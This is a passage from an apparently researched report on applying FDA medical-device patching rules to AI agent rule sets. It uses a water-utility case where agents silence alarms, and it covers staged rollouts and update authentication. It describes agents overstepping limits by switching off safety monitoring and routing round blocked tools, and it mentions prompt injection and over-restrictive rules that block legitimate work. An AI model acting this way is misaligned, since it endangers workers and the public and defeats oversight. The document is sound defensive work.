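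Two of the FDA's worked examples show how much those protections matter. In both, the device has an open communication port that it does not use. In one, a design feature prevents remote loading of unauthorised firmware (the software built into a device), so an attacker would need physical access and the risk is controlled. In the other, the risk is uncontrolled because nothing stops an attacker from installing firmware that interferes with essential performance. A gap in an agent's rule set could likewise deserve different ratings at two plants.

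### Why most patches need no advance notice

US regulations require device makers to report certain corrections promptly, including those that reduce a risk to health. A patch for a controlled risk does not have that purpose, because the risk to patients was already acceptable. The FDA calls such patches "routine" and treats them as improvements to the device. A maker can usually release one without advance notice, a correction report or a new review. But a patch that significantly changes the design may need clearance, and makers of devices in the highest risk class include routine patches in their annual reports.

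A risk can be controlled even when attack code is public. In another of the FDA's examples, a researcher publishes code that exploits a four-year-old flaw in a chemistry analyser's database software. An intruder could read patients' information but not change it. The maker rates the risk as controlled, tells its customers about the problem and gives them the secure setting.

The FDA expects most security fixes to be routine and does not require advance notice of them. Requiring notice for each one would delay patches, and makers would probably save them up to reduce the paperwork. Makers must still test each patch to make sure it works and does not create other risks. Even without the notice requirement, most makers still lag on both the speed and the security of their updates, according to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*.

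The arrangement also has a weakness that would carry over to AI agents. The maker rates its own flaw, and if it rates the flaw "controlled", it does not have to report it to the regulator.

### What the 30-day and 60-day limits require

The FDA wants makers to fix an uncontrolled risk as quickly as possible, and the law requires them to report it. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting requirement if a maker meets four conditions:

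- Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, the maker tells its customers, identifies temporary protections and prepares a plan to fix it.
- Within 60 days of learning about it, the maker fixes the flaw, tests the change and distributes it.
- The maker actively participates in an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices, and gives it copies of its messages to customers.

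A maker that misses the 30-day or 60-day limit has to report the flaw, and it is still supposed to act sooner than those limits if it can. Both periods start when the maker learns of the flaw, so a slow investigation leaves less time for the fix. A maker that leaves an uncontrolled risk in place may be breaking the law and may face enforcement.

In the 30-day message, the maker has to describe the flaw and its likely impact, explain any compensating controls, and say that it is working on the problem and will announce when a fix is available. The message does not have to include a fix. In one example, a maker with no patch ready tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks. This controls the risk, but the maker decides that disconnection is not workable in the long term and distributes a patch within 60 days. The FDA adds that a protection or fix should not create more risk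 to the device's safety and essential performance than the original flaw did.

The fourth condition is that the maker actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), which collects reports of threats and flaws and passes them on to its members. To count as an active participant, the maker must belong to an ISAO that covers medical devices and has written policies on matters such as privacy. The maker must also share what it knows about flaws and have a documented process for acting on what it receives. Members can ask for legal protection that keeps the information they share out of freedom-of-information releases, regulatory use and civil lawsuits. This gives companies some reason to share failures they would prefer to keep quiet.

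Whether a maker belongs to an ISAO can change its obligations, even when it acts quickly. In another example, the maker of an implant such as a pacemaker discovers that a password fixed in the software could let an unauthorised person reprogram the device. The maker distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to report to the FDA because it is not a member.

### What has changed since 2016

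The FDA has not rewritten the 2016 guidance, but its current copy adds a cover note about a new quality regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026. The next day, the agency issued a revised *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which covers the security information makers submit before a device goes on sale and still refers them to the 2016 guidance for controlled and uncontrolled risk. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA issued the revision under a procedure for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

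Congress made the larger change in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect in March 2023 and applies when a maker seeks permission to sell a "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA considers a device able to connect if it has a USB or serial port, even if the maker never meant it to go online, so a medical device that a hospital keeps air-gapped could still qualify.

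Section 524B requires a plan for finding and addressing flaws, a list of the device's software components, and two kinds of patch. For known unacceptable vulnerabilities, the maker must provide patches on a regular cycle and justify the cycle's length. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, it must provide them outside the cycle, as soon as possible. Failing to meet these patching duties is a prohibited act. The statute sets no deadline in days for either kind of patch, so the 60-day figure still comes only from the 2016 guidance.

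These duties cover making a patch available but not getting it installed. The FDA therefore recommends that makers track how long they take to produce a patch and, as far as they know, how long it takes to reach every device in use. It also recommends separate assessments for devices running different versions. The water utility would need separate assessments because its online, monthly and hand-updated gateways will run different rule sets for weeks.

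#### Approving a class of changes in advance

A security patch usually doesn't change a device's medical function, but the makers of AI devices also want to change how their products behave. A predetermined change control plan describes certain future changes in advance, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares them to the programming practice of writing tests before code, except that the regulator approves the tests.

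An operator could use the same idea for agents. It might approve in advance any update that only changes "allow" to "ask" for certain tools and passes agreed tests. Updates that restrict pump commands would still need individual review, since a stricter rule can be dangerous there. Advance approval would save time in an emergency because the operator would already have settled any disagreements.

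#### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The agency says on its web page that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. It is still relevant to rule sets because it deals with changes to an AI system's guardrails as well as its model.

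Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for controlling such changes, ranging from having the maker document a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change is made. The agency also asks about the problem of silent model swaps, specifically how makers should detect and evaluate updates to a model that another company supplies.

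The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might periodically repeat their original tests, have clinicians review samples of the device's output, and look for gradual declines in performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this approach because a study before sale tests only one version at one point in time. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its reasoning applies well to agents, whose tools and tasks keep changing.

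Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more cautious. In her firm's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, and the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Current quality rules require new checks when a maker changes the design, but a generative AI device's performance may drift without any distinct change. The trade would also be hard to make for air-gapped agents or for operators that refuse to share data.

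### When the update carries its own risk

A security update does not always need to be installed immediately, even when the flaw it fixes affects hundreds of thousands of people. In August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, publicly claimed that St. Jude Medical's devices had security flaws. The company disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). Abbott acquired St. Jude in January 2017 and began a series of security updates that month. The FDA approved the firmware update for the pacemakers themselves on 23 August 2017, about a year after the claims became public.

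CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* gives the text of the FDA's notice, which covered 465,000 implanted devices in the United States. Someone with commercially available equipment could drain a pacemaker's battery or make the device pace the heart incorrectly. There were no known reports of patient harm. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) gave the worst flaw a CVSS score of 7.5 out of 10, but an attacker would have had to be near the patient and have considerable skill.

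The update required a visit to a clinic and took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, gave failure rates from the company's earlier firmware updates. The last column of the table below applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

| Failure | Published rate | Expected cases if every device were updated |
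|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of the device's programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

Doctors can re-enter lost settings, but a complete loss of function could kill a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker. The update would have caused about 14 such failures if every patient had received it, and it guarded against an attack that nobody was known to have carried out on a patient.

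The balance also differed between patients, so the FDA and Abbott told them to discuss the update with their doctors at the next regular visit. The doctor was to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, the age of the device and the patient's preference. For patients who depended on pacing, Abbott suggested doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the device if necessary. Neither Abbott nor the FDA recommended removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

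*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. That is reassuring, but if complete failures occur at a rate of three in 100,000, a study would need about 33,000 patients to expect one. The 25% figure also shows that installation can lag far behind release.

When Abbott updated the firmware of its implantable defibrillators in 2018, some devices could not accept the update. According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, these had an option to switch off radio communication, which removed the attacker's route without changing the firmware.

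### Rating the silenced alarm

A water utility can follow the FDA's steps by assessing the risk to plant workers and customers instead of patients, although it is not legally required to.

The failure's exploitability is rated high. An ordinary request from a technician can trigger it, without an attacker, special access or technical skill. The publisher has reproduced it, and no fix is available yet. It could also happen often across the fleet even if it is rare for any one agent. The utility's agents take a million actions a day, so if one action in ten million switched off monitoring, the failure would occur about once every ten days.

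Severity depends on which alarm the agent switches off. Losing a warning about a blocked filter on a spare pump would be negligible, but losing a warning about a chlorine leak could be critical. The rule set lets the agent switch off either, so the reasonable worst case is critical.

Some plants may have protections that make the risk acceptable, such as a separate gas alarm that the agent cannot reach. The publisher does not know which plants have them or where monitoring is already off, so it should rate the danger as uncontrolled across the fleet. The operator can lower a plant's rating once it has evidence of independent protection there.

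The most urgent step is to turn monitoring back on. The new rule would stop an agent from silencing another alarm without approval, but it would not restore one that an agent has already silenced. A reasonable timetable, counted from the day the publisher received the log, might be:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The publisher warns the operator. Staff check monitoring at all 40 plants, restore it where necessary and stop asking agents to silence alarms. Where possible, the operator removes the agents' access to monitoring settings. |
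| Day 7 | The 1,600 online gateways have the tested rule. |
| Day 38 | The 300 gateways that synchronise monthly have it. |
| Day 60 | Staff have installed it on the last 100 gateways by hand. |

The FDA's 30-day limit for warning customers is much too long here, because the publisher can reach its one customer by telephone. The seven-day deadline is an estimate of how long it takes to write and test a short rule that covers the monitoring tool, the configuration files and the background service. A gateway that synchronised just before the release could wait another 31 days to synchronise again, so it might not receive the rule until day 38. An extra synchronisation would shorten the wait.

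The day-60 deadline comes from the FDA's outer limit but is stricter, because the last installation must be finished by then, whereas the FDA requires only that the maker has distributed the fix. After the release, staff would have to update about two gateways a day. Each gateway relies on the temporary measures until it is updated, so the operator should check that those measures are still working. If someone got hurt or the checks found monitoring off at many plants, the later deadlines should be made earlier.

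The fix also has to pass the FDA's test of not creating more risk than the flaw. At a plant with no night staff, the new rule might make a request to change monitoring wait until morning. This would delay some maintenance, but monitoring would stay on until then, so the new rule is probably much safer than the old one.

### How well the method fits AI agents

Under the 2016 guidance, accidental triggering counts as exploitation, and the FDA repeated in 2026 that security failures can be unintentional. But CVSS is about attackers, so some of its questions make little sense for the alarm failure. For example, the publisher can't rate the attack's complexity because there is no attack.

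An agent falls somewhere between an attacker and an ordinary software fault. An occasional fault may be tolerable until an attacker learns to trigger it at will, which is one reason the FDA wants security risks assessed separately. An agent need not intend harm, but when one route is blocked, it may try others until it finishes the task, so it can find a rare gap more often than random use would.

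Early disclosure is safer for purely accidental failures than for security flaws. A security warning can help criminals, but warning technicians about a risky request will not lead them to make it more often. This advantage shrinks if someone could cause the same failure deliberately, for instance by hiding an instruction in a document that the agent reads.

#### Estimating how often an agent will fail

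The FDA uses exploitability because it cannot estimate how likely a cyberattack is from past data. Agent failures are a little easier to measure, since a publisher can repeat a task on its test fleet, but it takes many clean runs to show that a failure is rare. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, it could be as high as one in 1,000. If technicians at the 40 plants made a total of 50 similar requests a day, that could mean one failure every 20 days on average. The estimate also applies only to the tasks, tools and model in the test.

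A publisher can avoid estimating the probability by setting it to one, but then the rating depends only on severity, and nearly every gap in the rules of an agent that works near dangerous equipment would become urgent. The publisher would do better to ask whether ordinary use can trigger the failure, whether anyone has reproduced it, and how long it would go unnoticed. The FDA's grid doesn't include that last factor, which is much of what makes a silenced alarm dangerous.

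The grid in the 2026 discussion paper suits agents better in one respect, because neither of its axes involves an attacker. As Innolitics describes it, one axis measures how independently a system acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, so autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Under the utility's old rules, the agent could switch off monitoring without anyone approving the method, which puts that action near the autonomous end. The new rule would move it into the supervised range. But the grid ranks what a system does and does not set a deadline for fixing a new flaw.

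#### Agents without an essential function or a regulator

A pacemaker's essential function is obvious, and its maker specifies how much degradation is acceptable. The water utility could likewise list in advance the alarms and equipment that must keep working when it uses maintenance agents. Essential functions are harder to identify for a general assistant on a laptop, because its owner may use it for both tax returns and programming. Its publisher could rank dangers by what they put at risk, such as money, passwords or irreplaceable files. The FDA's severity scale would not help with passwords, since it does not count the loss of confidential information as patient harm.

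The FDA's deadlines also work partly because missing them has consequences. Most AI agents have no regulator to receive a report or question a publisher's rating. EU product law imposes some duties on suppliers, but elsewhere a deadline's force may depend entirely on the contract. Both those who report a flaw and the company responsible for it can have money at stake, as Muddy Waters and St. Jude did. An operator could therefore ask for a contract that lets it raise a danger's rating without the publisher's agreement, requires the publisher to give evidence before lowering a rating, and penalizes late warnings.

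## Testing a rule change, releasing it in stages and reversing it

The utility's publisher has seven days to get a tested rule onto the 1,600 online gateways. Writing the rule may take an hour. The publisher spends most of the week checking it for unintended effects, because a rule that blocks the wrong action on one gateway will probably block it on many others.

An engineer changes a copy of the active rule set and runs it against past incidents and ordinary work. Some devices then run it in shadow mode, recording what the new rule would have blocked without blocking anything. If the records look right, a few devices start to enforce the rule, and the publisher then either widens the release or withdraws it.

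### Changing a copy and testing it on three pools

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber manages rule changes for its customer-facing agents. A filter model checks each request and each answer against a written policy for that agent. Engineers change a policy by editing and testing a clone, never the running version. The version they approve stays the same through shadow mode, limited release and full use, so nobody can add a late correction that hasn't been tested.

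A candidate policy has to pass on three pools of examples. The last column below adapts them to the water utility.

| Pool | Uber's examples | Possible examples for the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Clear-cut cases that every version must get right | Reading a sensor, restarting a pump, switching monitoring back on |
| Adversarial | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and difficult borderline cases | The alarm request in many wordings, and all three ways of switching monitoring off |
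| Production | A sample of live traffic | Recorded actions that the operator has agreed to share |

Uber sets thresholds in advance for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and a candidate must meet them on all three pools. Pal and colleagues leave the acceptable error rates to each application. The utility's publisher might require a candidate to score perfectly on the golden pool, block all three ways of switching monitoring off, and wrongly block no more than one action in 10,000 on the production pool.

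Examples that prompted a change cannot also be used to judge it, so Uber separates them from the test examples beforehand and keeps near-duplicates in the same set. If the publisher tested its rule only on the technician's original request, a rule that matched only that sentence would pass. The publisher needs to test the rule on differently worded alarm requests from other plants.

Live traffic is unlabeled, so someone has to decide which actions a rule should have blocked. Uber gives each example to a stronger model without the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. A disagreement counts as an error only after a person has reviewed it. In production, Uber's filters wrongly block fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allow fewer than 2% of those they should block.

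Action rules are easier to test than filters because a publisher can replay recorded actions through the old and new rule sets and read only the decisions that differ. At the speed Aravind measured for AgentWall, replaying the utility's million daily actions would take a little over three minutes. But the log has to contain whatever the rule depends on. For example, a replay cannot test a rule that allows monitoring to be turned off while a technician replaces a sensor if the log contains nothing about the sensor.

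The tests should also compare the new version with the current one on usefulness as well as safety. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes such a procedure for changing the instructions of Kicker, a personal health assistant. Kicker's developers submitted two deliberately risky edits, with repairs, on three models. The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 on risk and eight on usefulness, and kept the existing instructions whenever nothing passed. Instructions to an agent are looser than rules in a mediator, but a publisher that measured only risk would have had no reason to reject those eight.

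### Three failures in thirty

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare measurement of rules that engineers add after deployment. The team built a mediator that checks actions from several agents against one shared set of rules, then installed new rules without changing the agents or their models. A typical rule barred an agent from copying a phone number from the user's contacts into a calendar entry.

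The mediator handled 27 of 30 test cases correctly. The six core cases were actions that it had allowed before the update and that matched the new rule exactly, and it blocked all six afterwards. Another 12 cases differed from the rule in some respect, such as the source of the data or the destination, and it handled 11 of them correctly. The last 12 tested edge cases in the matching, and it handled ten correctly.

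All three failures came from how the software compared values. It accepted a short string of digits, or just the last part of a number, as a match for a stored phone number. It also treated capital and small letters in an email address as different. The new rules had taken effect, so a test that checked only for that would have given a perfect score.

A larger test of the same mediator shows how much an error rate depends on the choice of cases. The mediator wrongly blocked 10 of 128 legitimate actions, or 7.8%. All ten involved harmless values, such as order numbers and room codes, that Chen and colleagues had picked because they looked sensitive. It blocked none of the 112 ordinary actions. A publisher who saw only the 7.8% overall rate, or only the zero rate for ordinary actions, would badly misjudge the rule.

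### Whether an added prohibition is always safe

A change that only adds prohibitions may seem safe to release without most of this testing. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses that idea to decide which changes a machine may accept without a person. Its system, Edge Skillguard, checks requests that could move something physical, such as a door lock. An agent can unlock the front door only if it has a current permission from the home's main agent, a sensor reading less than 30 seconds old shows that a resident is present, and the home is not in vacation or lockdown mode.

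When someone installs a policy, Edge Skillguard automatically checks that it has a valid format, keeps the mandatory conditions for permission, and still allows one request known to be legitimate. The researchers had local language models, in six configurations, translate five written policies into this format. Of the 30 results, 28 passed on the first attempt. The other two left out a mandatory condition and passed after the model received the error message.

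The system accepts later automatic changes only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Formally, A′ ⊆ A, where A and A′ are the sets of requests that the old and new policies allow. The system can check this by comparing the policies' conditions one by one. Shortening the 30-second limit to 15 seconds passes, but extending it to 120 seconds needs the owner's approval. The researchers asked the models for 12 tightened and 12 loosened policies, and the models wrote all 24. The system accepted every tightened policy and rejected every loosened one.

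The gate stops an update from widening an agent's permissions, but it does not ensure that the agent can still do its work. Millstone and colleagues' rule that an agent's policy can only narrow its permissions has the same limitation. The gate requires the actions allowed after the update to be a subset of those allowed before it (A′ ⊆ A), so a policy that allows nothing would pass. A safe update must also allow every action in N, the set of necessary actions (N ⊆ A′).

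One of the tightened policies in the experiment comes close to this for part of the day. It lets the agent unlock the front door only when night mode is off, so at night the agent would refuse every request to unlock it, including one to let in a paramedic. The owner may want that, but the gate accepted the change without the owner's confirmation. The check at installation includes a test with a known legitimate request, but the gate for later changes checks only whether they tighten the policy.

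The utility's proposed update has a similar flaw, because it requires approval for any change to monitoring. Suppose an agent has switched off monitoring so that a technician can replace a sensor, and the update arrives before the job is finished. The agent now needs approval to switch monitoring back on. If the technician has gone home and nobody is there to approve it, monitoring stays off, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. The rule should require approval for switching monitoring off but always allow the agent to switch it on. A rule against stopping the background service needs the same care, because restarting a service involves stopping it first.

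Extra prohibitions can also do less dramatic harm, which a team that counts only missed attacks would not notice before release. On Uber's benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to an already refined list of permitted ones cut wrong approvals from 4.7% to 2.0%, but it raised wrong blocks from 3.6% to 8.2% and slightly reduced overall accuracy.

If a filter model reads its policy as text, nobody can prove that a change tightens the policy. An added sentence may alter how the model reads the others, and Pal and colleagues had to remove overlaps between permitted and forbidden entries because the overlaps made the model less certain. A publisher can still use Zhan and colleagues' gate for action rules, provided that it runs the golden pool, in effect a partial list of N, after every change.

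### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The best-known failure of a security update involved a file of detection rules. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program, the Falcon sensor, that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. The company updates the program itself fairly cautiously, but it also sends out small content files that describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, the company released these files 10 to 12 times a day and sent them to all customers at once.

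CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template added in a new version of the sensor in February 2024. The template was for rules about attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields for a rule to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

For months, the mismatch had no effect. Every rule written from the template had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the twenty-first field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases used wildcards there too. The template passed a stress test, and several rules based on it went out to customers without causing problems.

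On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the twenty-first field. The company's validation software approved the file because the software was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. When the sensor tried to compare the twenty-first value, it read past the end of its list. That part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

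CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike’s 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*. By then it had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that kept crashing at startup. On 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

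CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that customers could keep their sensors one or two versions behind the latest release. Many did so to protect themselves, testing the newest version while running the previous one in production, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage*. This did not help, because the setting applied to the sensor software and not to its content files.

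CrowdStrike then changed its software and its release process. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the tests put a real pattern in every field. Each new rule goes to a small group of machines first and then to larger and larger groups, with a waiting period at each step. Customers can schedule content installation differently for different groups of machines or hold a group at a particular version, according to IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike’s outage impact IT teams?* (2025). CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* adds that a sensor can now detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode.

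An agent's rule set is the same kind of file. It contains patterns that another program interprets, it changes often, and it looks too small to need as much caution as a program update. Gateways running older versions of that program may also interpret the rules differently.

The case also shows that a long record of passed tests can mean very little. Developers can check whether their tests detect faults by deliberately introducing some. Zhan and colleagues wrote eight faulty versions of their rule checker, including one that ignored prohibitions and one that let a request through when information was missing. Each version failed at least one test. A similar exercise at CrowdStrike, with one input deliberately removed, might have shown that no test used the last field.

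### What shadow mode can and cannot find

Shadow mode lets a publisher try a rule on real work that its test pools may have missed. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which PayPal's staff and software reach more than 100 AI models. The gateway enforces rules about who may use each model and how much they may spend. It always measures usage, but a separate switch determines whether spending limits block anything, so administrators can watch a new limit operate before it affects anyone. They can also test a draft limit against recorded spending. This matters because a monthly limit counts what a person has already spent that month, so it could cut them off as soon as it takes effect.

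At the utility, 20 gateways in shadow mode would produce 10,000 decisions a day. Staff would need to review only those where the old and new rules give different results. If the new rule would have stopped an agent from switching monitoring back on, staff would see this in the review before the rule affected any plant.

However, a device in shadow mode still has to load the new rule and evaluate it. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers when the sensor evaluated it, before the sensor could block anything. The publisher should therefore introduce shadow mode in stages too, because turning it on across the whole fleet at once would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

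Shadow mode also cannot show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because it never refuses anything. An agent that cannot use the monitoring tool may edit the configuration file instead. To see how agents react, the publisher has to enforce the rule, preferably on its test fleet, where the alarms are not real.

At the utility, the operator has already temporarily removed the agents' access to monitoring settings where it could. Agents will rarely ask for a tool they no longer have, so a quiet day in shadow mode may only mean that nothing tested the rule. Replayed logs from before the incident are better evidence.

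### How much a small release proves

Even a very low false-block rate can be a serious problem across a fleet. If the new rule set wrongly blocks 0.01% of legitimate actions, the utility's million daily actions include about 100 wrong blocks. Each gateway has one every 20 days on average, so a technician at one plant might dismiss it as a glitch, and only someone who adds up the reports from all 40 plants would see the pattern.

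In the earlier example, an agent switched off monitoring once in ten million actions, or about once every ten days. At 100 wrong blocks a day, the rule set would stop 1,000 legitimate actions for each dangerous one. A narrow rule avoids most of these wrong blocks. If agents change monitoring settings only 50 times a day, a rule that applies only to those changes can wrongly block at most 50 actions a day.

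To show with 95% confidence that the new rule wrongly blocks fewer than 0.01% of legitimate actions, the publisher needs to observe about 30,000 legitimate actions with none blocked. Sixty gateways produce that many in a day. Testing for failures of whole devices makes the release slower to widen, because each gateway counts as only one observation.

Suppose that 300 gateways enforce the new rule for a day and none fails. The 3/n estimate for clean test runs applies here too, as long as the gateways fail independently. It approximates the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%:

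(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

At that rate, about 17 of the other 1,700 gateways would fail. That might be acceptable if a failure delays a report, but not if it leaves a pump off.

The assumption of independence is weak here because computers with the same software fail for the same reason, as they did in the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose the 300 gateways are all at six plants, and the rule either works at every gateway in a plant or fails at all of them. The publisher then has six observations instead of 300, and the upper bound rises to 39%. The first devices should therefore cover every combination of hardware, operating system and equipment in the fleet, including the old gateways that staff avoid changing. A trial at only the newest plant, with the most helpful staff, would run smoothly but provide little information about the others.

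A release that meets the seven-day deadline could look like this:

| Day | Step | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write the rule, then run it on the three pools and the test fleet | It meets every threshold |
| 3 | Shadow mode on 20 varied gateways | No crashes, and reviewers find no wrong blocks |
| 4 | Enforce on those 20, and start shadow mode on 280 more | No necessary action blocked, and no agent finds a way round the rule |
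| 5 | Enforce on all 300 | No failures in 24 hours |
| 6–7 | Enforce on the other 1,300 online gateways, in two batches | Stop if a fault appears in the first batch |

One day of enforcement will not reveal a problem with a task that agents do once a month. The publisher can catch some of these problems by replaying at least a month of old logs on day 2. Gateways that synchronise monthly have some protection because the online ones will have used the rule first. But a fault that occurs only on the 100 hand-updated gateways will not appear until staff install the rule there, so staff should update a few first and check them before continuing.

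If a danger is already hurting people, the publisher may have to shorten the stages. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (Tolay, 2026) proposes that automatic blocks on small networked devices should be reversible and end after a set time, with stricter safeguards where a wrong block could do harm. The design is untested, but an expiry date suits a rushed prohibition. If nobody confirms the rule within two days, it lapses, and the operator must keep its other temporary measures until a tested rule arrives. Even in an emergency, the publisher should run the golden pool and try the file on a few real devices, since both take minutes.

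### Putting the old rules back

Suppose version 41 is the utility's old rule set and version 42 contains the new rule. On day 6, version 42 turns out to block pump restarts at some plants. The publisher can't fix this by sending version 41 again, because a well-designed device rejects any version number lower than the one it has. Otherwise, an attacker could bring back old weaknesses. Instead, the publisher copies the rules of version 41 into a new file, numbers it 43 and signs it. Devices then accept it as an ordinary update.

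The publisher can prepare version 43 before releasing version 42, to save time if something goes wrong. But an exact copy of version 41 would let agents silence alarms again. A better version 43 would combine version 41's rules with a plain ban on switching off monitoring. This would inconvenience technicians who need to replace sensors, but it would free the pumps without bringing back the original danger. Version 43 needs its own run through the golden pool, particularly if the agents' tools have changed since version 41.

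A device can sometimes recover without a new file. PayPal's gateway keeps the last good version of its policies if a new one fails to load. This protects against a damaged or badly formed update, but not against one that loads properly and then blocks the wrong action. CrowdStrike's file also loaded before it caused a crash. A gateway should therefore keep a copy of its previous rule set and return to it after repeated crashes. The recovery program that makes the switch should be small and not depend on the rules. The gateway should also report the switch, because it no longer has the latest protections.

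The publisher needs to know which devices have returned to the earlier rule. Sasidharan and colleagues distinguish the saved version of a policy from the version the gateway is enforcing, so administrators can see when a change has taken effect. Online devices could report which version they are enforcing within minutes of a reversal. A gateway that had synchronised just after the release of version 42 might keep the faulty rule for a month, and one updated by hand would keep it until the next visit. The publisher should hold version 42 back from both groups until the online gateways have run it for several days, even though this uses up some of the time before their deadlines.

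Reversing a rule change affects only what agents may do afterwards. If version 42 stopped an agent from restarting a pump, the pump may still be off after version 43 reverses the change. The publisher should use the mediators' logs to send the operator a list of every action the faulty rule blocked, so that staff can check the equipment and finish the work.

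## Checking that an update is authentic and current

When version 43 reaches a gateway, the gateway's software has to decide whether to activate it. The file could have come from the publisher, an intruder on the plant's network, or a memory stick left in a drawer for a year. Many gateways have to decide without being able to contact anyone who could confirm the file's origin.

### What the gateway checks

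The gateway first checks that the manifest was signed with a key it accepts, and that the publisher has not revoked (withdrawn) that key because it was stolen or replaced. It then hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. If both checks pass, the package is genuine, but it could still be old.

In a rollback attack, someone sends a device an old rule set that still has a valid signature. Anyone who had kept a copy of version 41 could bring back the silenced-alarm failure without stealing a signing key. The gateway therefore rejects any manifest whose sequence number is not higher than that of the installed manifest.

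A freeze attack withholds new updates so that the device keeps treating its old rule set as current. The sequence number does not reveal the attack, because no update with a lower number arrives. If the rule set has an expiry date, the gateway can report a problem when that date passes without a replacement, although it cannot determine whether the cause is an attack or a broken cable.

The gateway also has to check that the update is meant for it. *RFC 9124*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, lists the information that updates for small devices should carry. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to the document, a validly signed file for the wrong type of device can leave the device inoperable. For a rule set, the manifest should name the versions of the mediator that can interpret it. A compatibility field would not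 necessarily have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because nobody had noticed that the sensor supplied 20 values instead of 21.

Devices that have been offline for a long time need to check both the sequence number and the expiry date. Suppose one of the utility's hand-updated gateways still has version 38, the publisher has reached version 43, and an attacker offers the gateway version 41. The package passes the sequence number check because 41 is higher than 38. The expiry date stops the attack only if the gateway's clock is right.

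Moran and colleagues suggest showing a person the expiry date and asking them to confirm that it has not passed, because people usually know what day it is. This works against an intruder on the network, but not if the person at the keyboard is the attacker. In that case the device needs to get the time from a trusted server, which an air-gapped gateway cannot do.

### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

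Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much the later checks add to signatures and hashes. Their October 2026 experiment used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, with its software cut off from the network. The computer ran a language model that answered questions from 950 stored Wikipedia passages. Updates to the passages came as packages with a search index and a signed manifest.

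The device held the publisher's current key, an older key marked as revoked, and the sequence number of the installed package. The researchers compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted a signature from any key on the device and checked the hashes. The layered one required a signature from the key named in the manifest, and also checked revocation, sequence number, expiry and compatibility with the device's embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching.

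| Package | Basic checks | Layered checks | Reason for the layered result |
|---|---|---|---|
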